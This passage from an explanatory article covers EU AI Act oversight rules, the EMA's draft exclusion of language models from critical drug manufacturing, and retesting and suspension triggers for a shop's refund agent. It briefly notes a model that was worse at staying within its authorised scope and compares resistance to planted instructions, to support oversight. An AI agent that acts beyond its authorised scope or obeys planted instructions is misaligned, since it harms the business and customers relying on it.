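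Article 14 does require sign-off in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Elsewhere, an organisation could not replace those two people with an envelope, however much testing it did.

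The oversight rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

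The Act also requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, the developer does this assessment itself, according to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher. This is much closer to how organisations approve agents' envelopes today than to FDA's review of Gazyva.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the developer specified those changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. This exception resembles a predetermined change control plan.

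It is less clear whether the exception covers an agent whose supplier swaps one finished model for another, since the agent didn't learn anything in use. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that a change of software architecture that may affect compliance should lead to a new assessment, so a developer would be unwise to assume that a new model doesn't need one.

### Language models in drug factories

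Drug regulators have so far been more cautious about AI than about design spaces. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the Annex 22 draft of July 2025 would allow only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). In less critical work, a qualified person would have to ensure that the model's output is suitable.

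Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the draft never mentions agents. But an agent built on a language model would fall under the same exclusion. So the tablet factory could have an approved design space and still be barred from letting such an agent choose settings within it.

The exclusion is still a draft position, not binding law, and it may not last. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (2026) reports that responses to the draft suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July to collect evidence on possible safeguards. It asked experts how safeguards can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. According to Drapeau, no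 final text existed by 11 August, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from June give early 2027 as the publication date.

Drapeau argues that variable output alone isn't a good reason to exclude a model. Drug makers already validate biological tests that vary, and they rely on people, who vary even more. They measure the variation in both and keep it within limits. He is more concerned that a supplier can alter a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without the user being able to tell, because change control works poorly when the user can't see the changes that should trigger it.

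This seems right for the refund agent. The shop can run a request many times to measure how much the answers vary, but it can't correct for a change it doesn't know about.

### What an update does to the old evidence

A new version can be worse or better than the one before. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, whereas Claude Opus 5 resisted planted instructions better than Opus 4.8. Both were new models, and a small update might change behaviour much less. But the shop can't tell from a version number how much its agent's behaviour has changed.

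The draft of Annex 22 would require a company to document any change to a model, the system around it or the process it serves, and to decide whether the model needs new tests. A company that decides against testing would have to fully justify that decision. Whether an agent needs new tests depends on what changed and what each piece of evidence relied on.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that needs renewal |
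|---|---|---|
| New model version | Limits that separate software enforces, such as the daily cap | Error rates, stress tests and resistance to planted instructions |
| New instructions for the agent | The same limits | Error rates, including on requests the new instructions weren't meant to affect |
| New tool | The cap, if every payment still goes through the payment service | The worst-case loss and the check for dangerous combinations of permissions |
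| Different mix of customers | Error rates for each type of request, if requests within the type are still similar | The average error rate |

The last row applies even if nobody changes the agent. With the invented error rates used earlier, the agent makes about three wrong payments per thousand when 1% of requests combine a new account with outside text. If those requests rose to 20%, replacing requests that combine an old account with fixed fields only, the average would be about ten per thousand, just over the shop's limit. To detect such shifts, Annex 22's draft would also have companies monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data they tested.

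Frequent updates also limit how much the shop can learn about each version from real use. If a version paid 20 refunds a day for a year without an error, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 0.04% on its failure rate. After only 90 days without an error, the limit would be 0.17%, and after 30 days it would be 0.5%. The shop would learn much less about rare requests. In 90 days, it would see about 18 requests that combine a new account with outside text, and even if the version decided all 18 correctly, its failure rate on such requests could still be 15%.

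The shop therefore needs to run simulated tests on each new version. Repeating them takes less work than the first round, because somebody has already worked out the right answers. But the shop still needs some new requests each round, in case the developers have adjusted the agent to the old ones. Drapeau adds that users of an outside supplier's model can't prove that their test cases weren't in its training data.

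### Triggers for testing and suspension

An approval should list the events that end it. During a suspension, the agent can keep preparing refunds while the manager goes back to approving each one. The numbers in these triggers are suggestions for the shop, not established standards.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model version | Suspend until the new version passes the tests in the change plan |
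| Somebody changes the agent's instructions | Suspend until the agent passes the tests again |
| Somebody adds a tool or widens a permission | Suspend the affected actions and seek a new approval |
| More than 5% of requests combine a new account with outside text | Send those requests to the manager and test that type again |
| The manager finds a fourth wrong payment among the first 300 after an update | Suspend and investigate |
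| The agent discloses a customer's address without authority | Suspend immediately |
| A daily set of test requests gives unusual results | Suspend and ask the supplier what changed |
| A year passes without any of these events | Repeat the tests, because fraudsters may have found new methods |

The daily test is for changes that the supplier doesn't announce. The shop could send the agent the same 50 invented requests every morning, with payments switched off. If a hidden change affected a random 5% of requests, the set would have a 92% chance of including at least one affected request. A language model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the shop first has to learn how many usually differ from one day to the next. A better arrangement would be a contract that requires the supplier to keep the version fixed and give notice before replacing it.

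The trigger of four wrong payments is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems.

| Wrong payments per thousand after the update | Chance of suspension within 300 refunds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 40 | More than 99% |

The trigger would rarely stop an agent whose performance had not changed, and would almost always stop one that had become much worse. It is poor at catching a smaller decline, so the shop also needs the simulated tests. The table assumes that the manager notices every wrong payment. If she noticed only half, an agent making 20 errors per thousand would have a 35% chance of suspension instead of 85%. She should therefore check the order and payment records for these 300 refunds rather than glance at a prompt.

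Reviewing 300 refunds takes 15 days at the shop's usual volume. With six updates a year, the manager would review 1,800 refunds a year instead of 7,300. With an update every two weeks, each new review period would begin before she finished the last, and she would be back to signing off on every refund. An envelope therefore suits an agent whose supplier updates it a few times a year much better than one that changes often.

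The shop should also let whoever approved the envelope decide when a suspension ends, and ask them to record which new evidence justified ending it. The manager has an interest in ending it early, since every extra day means 20 more reviews.
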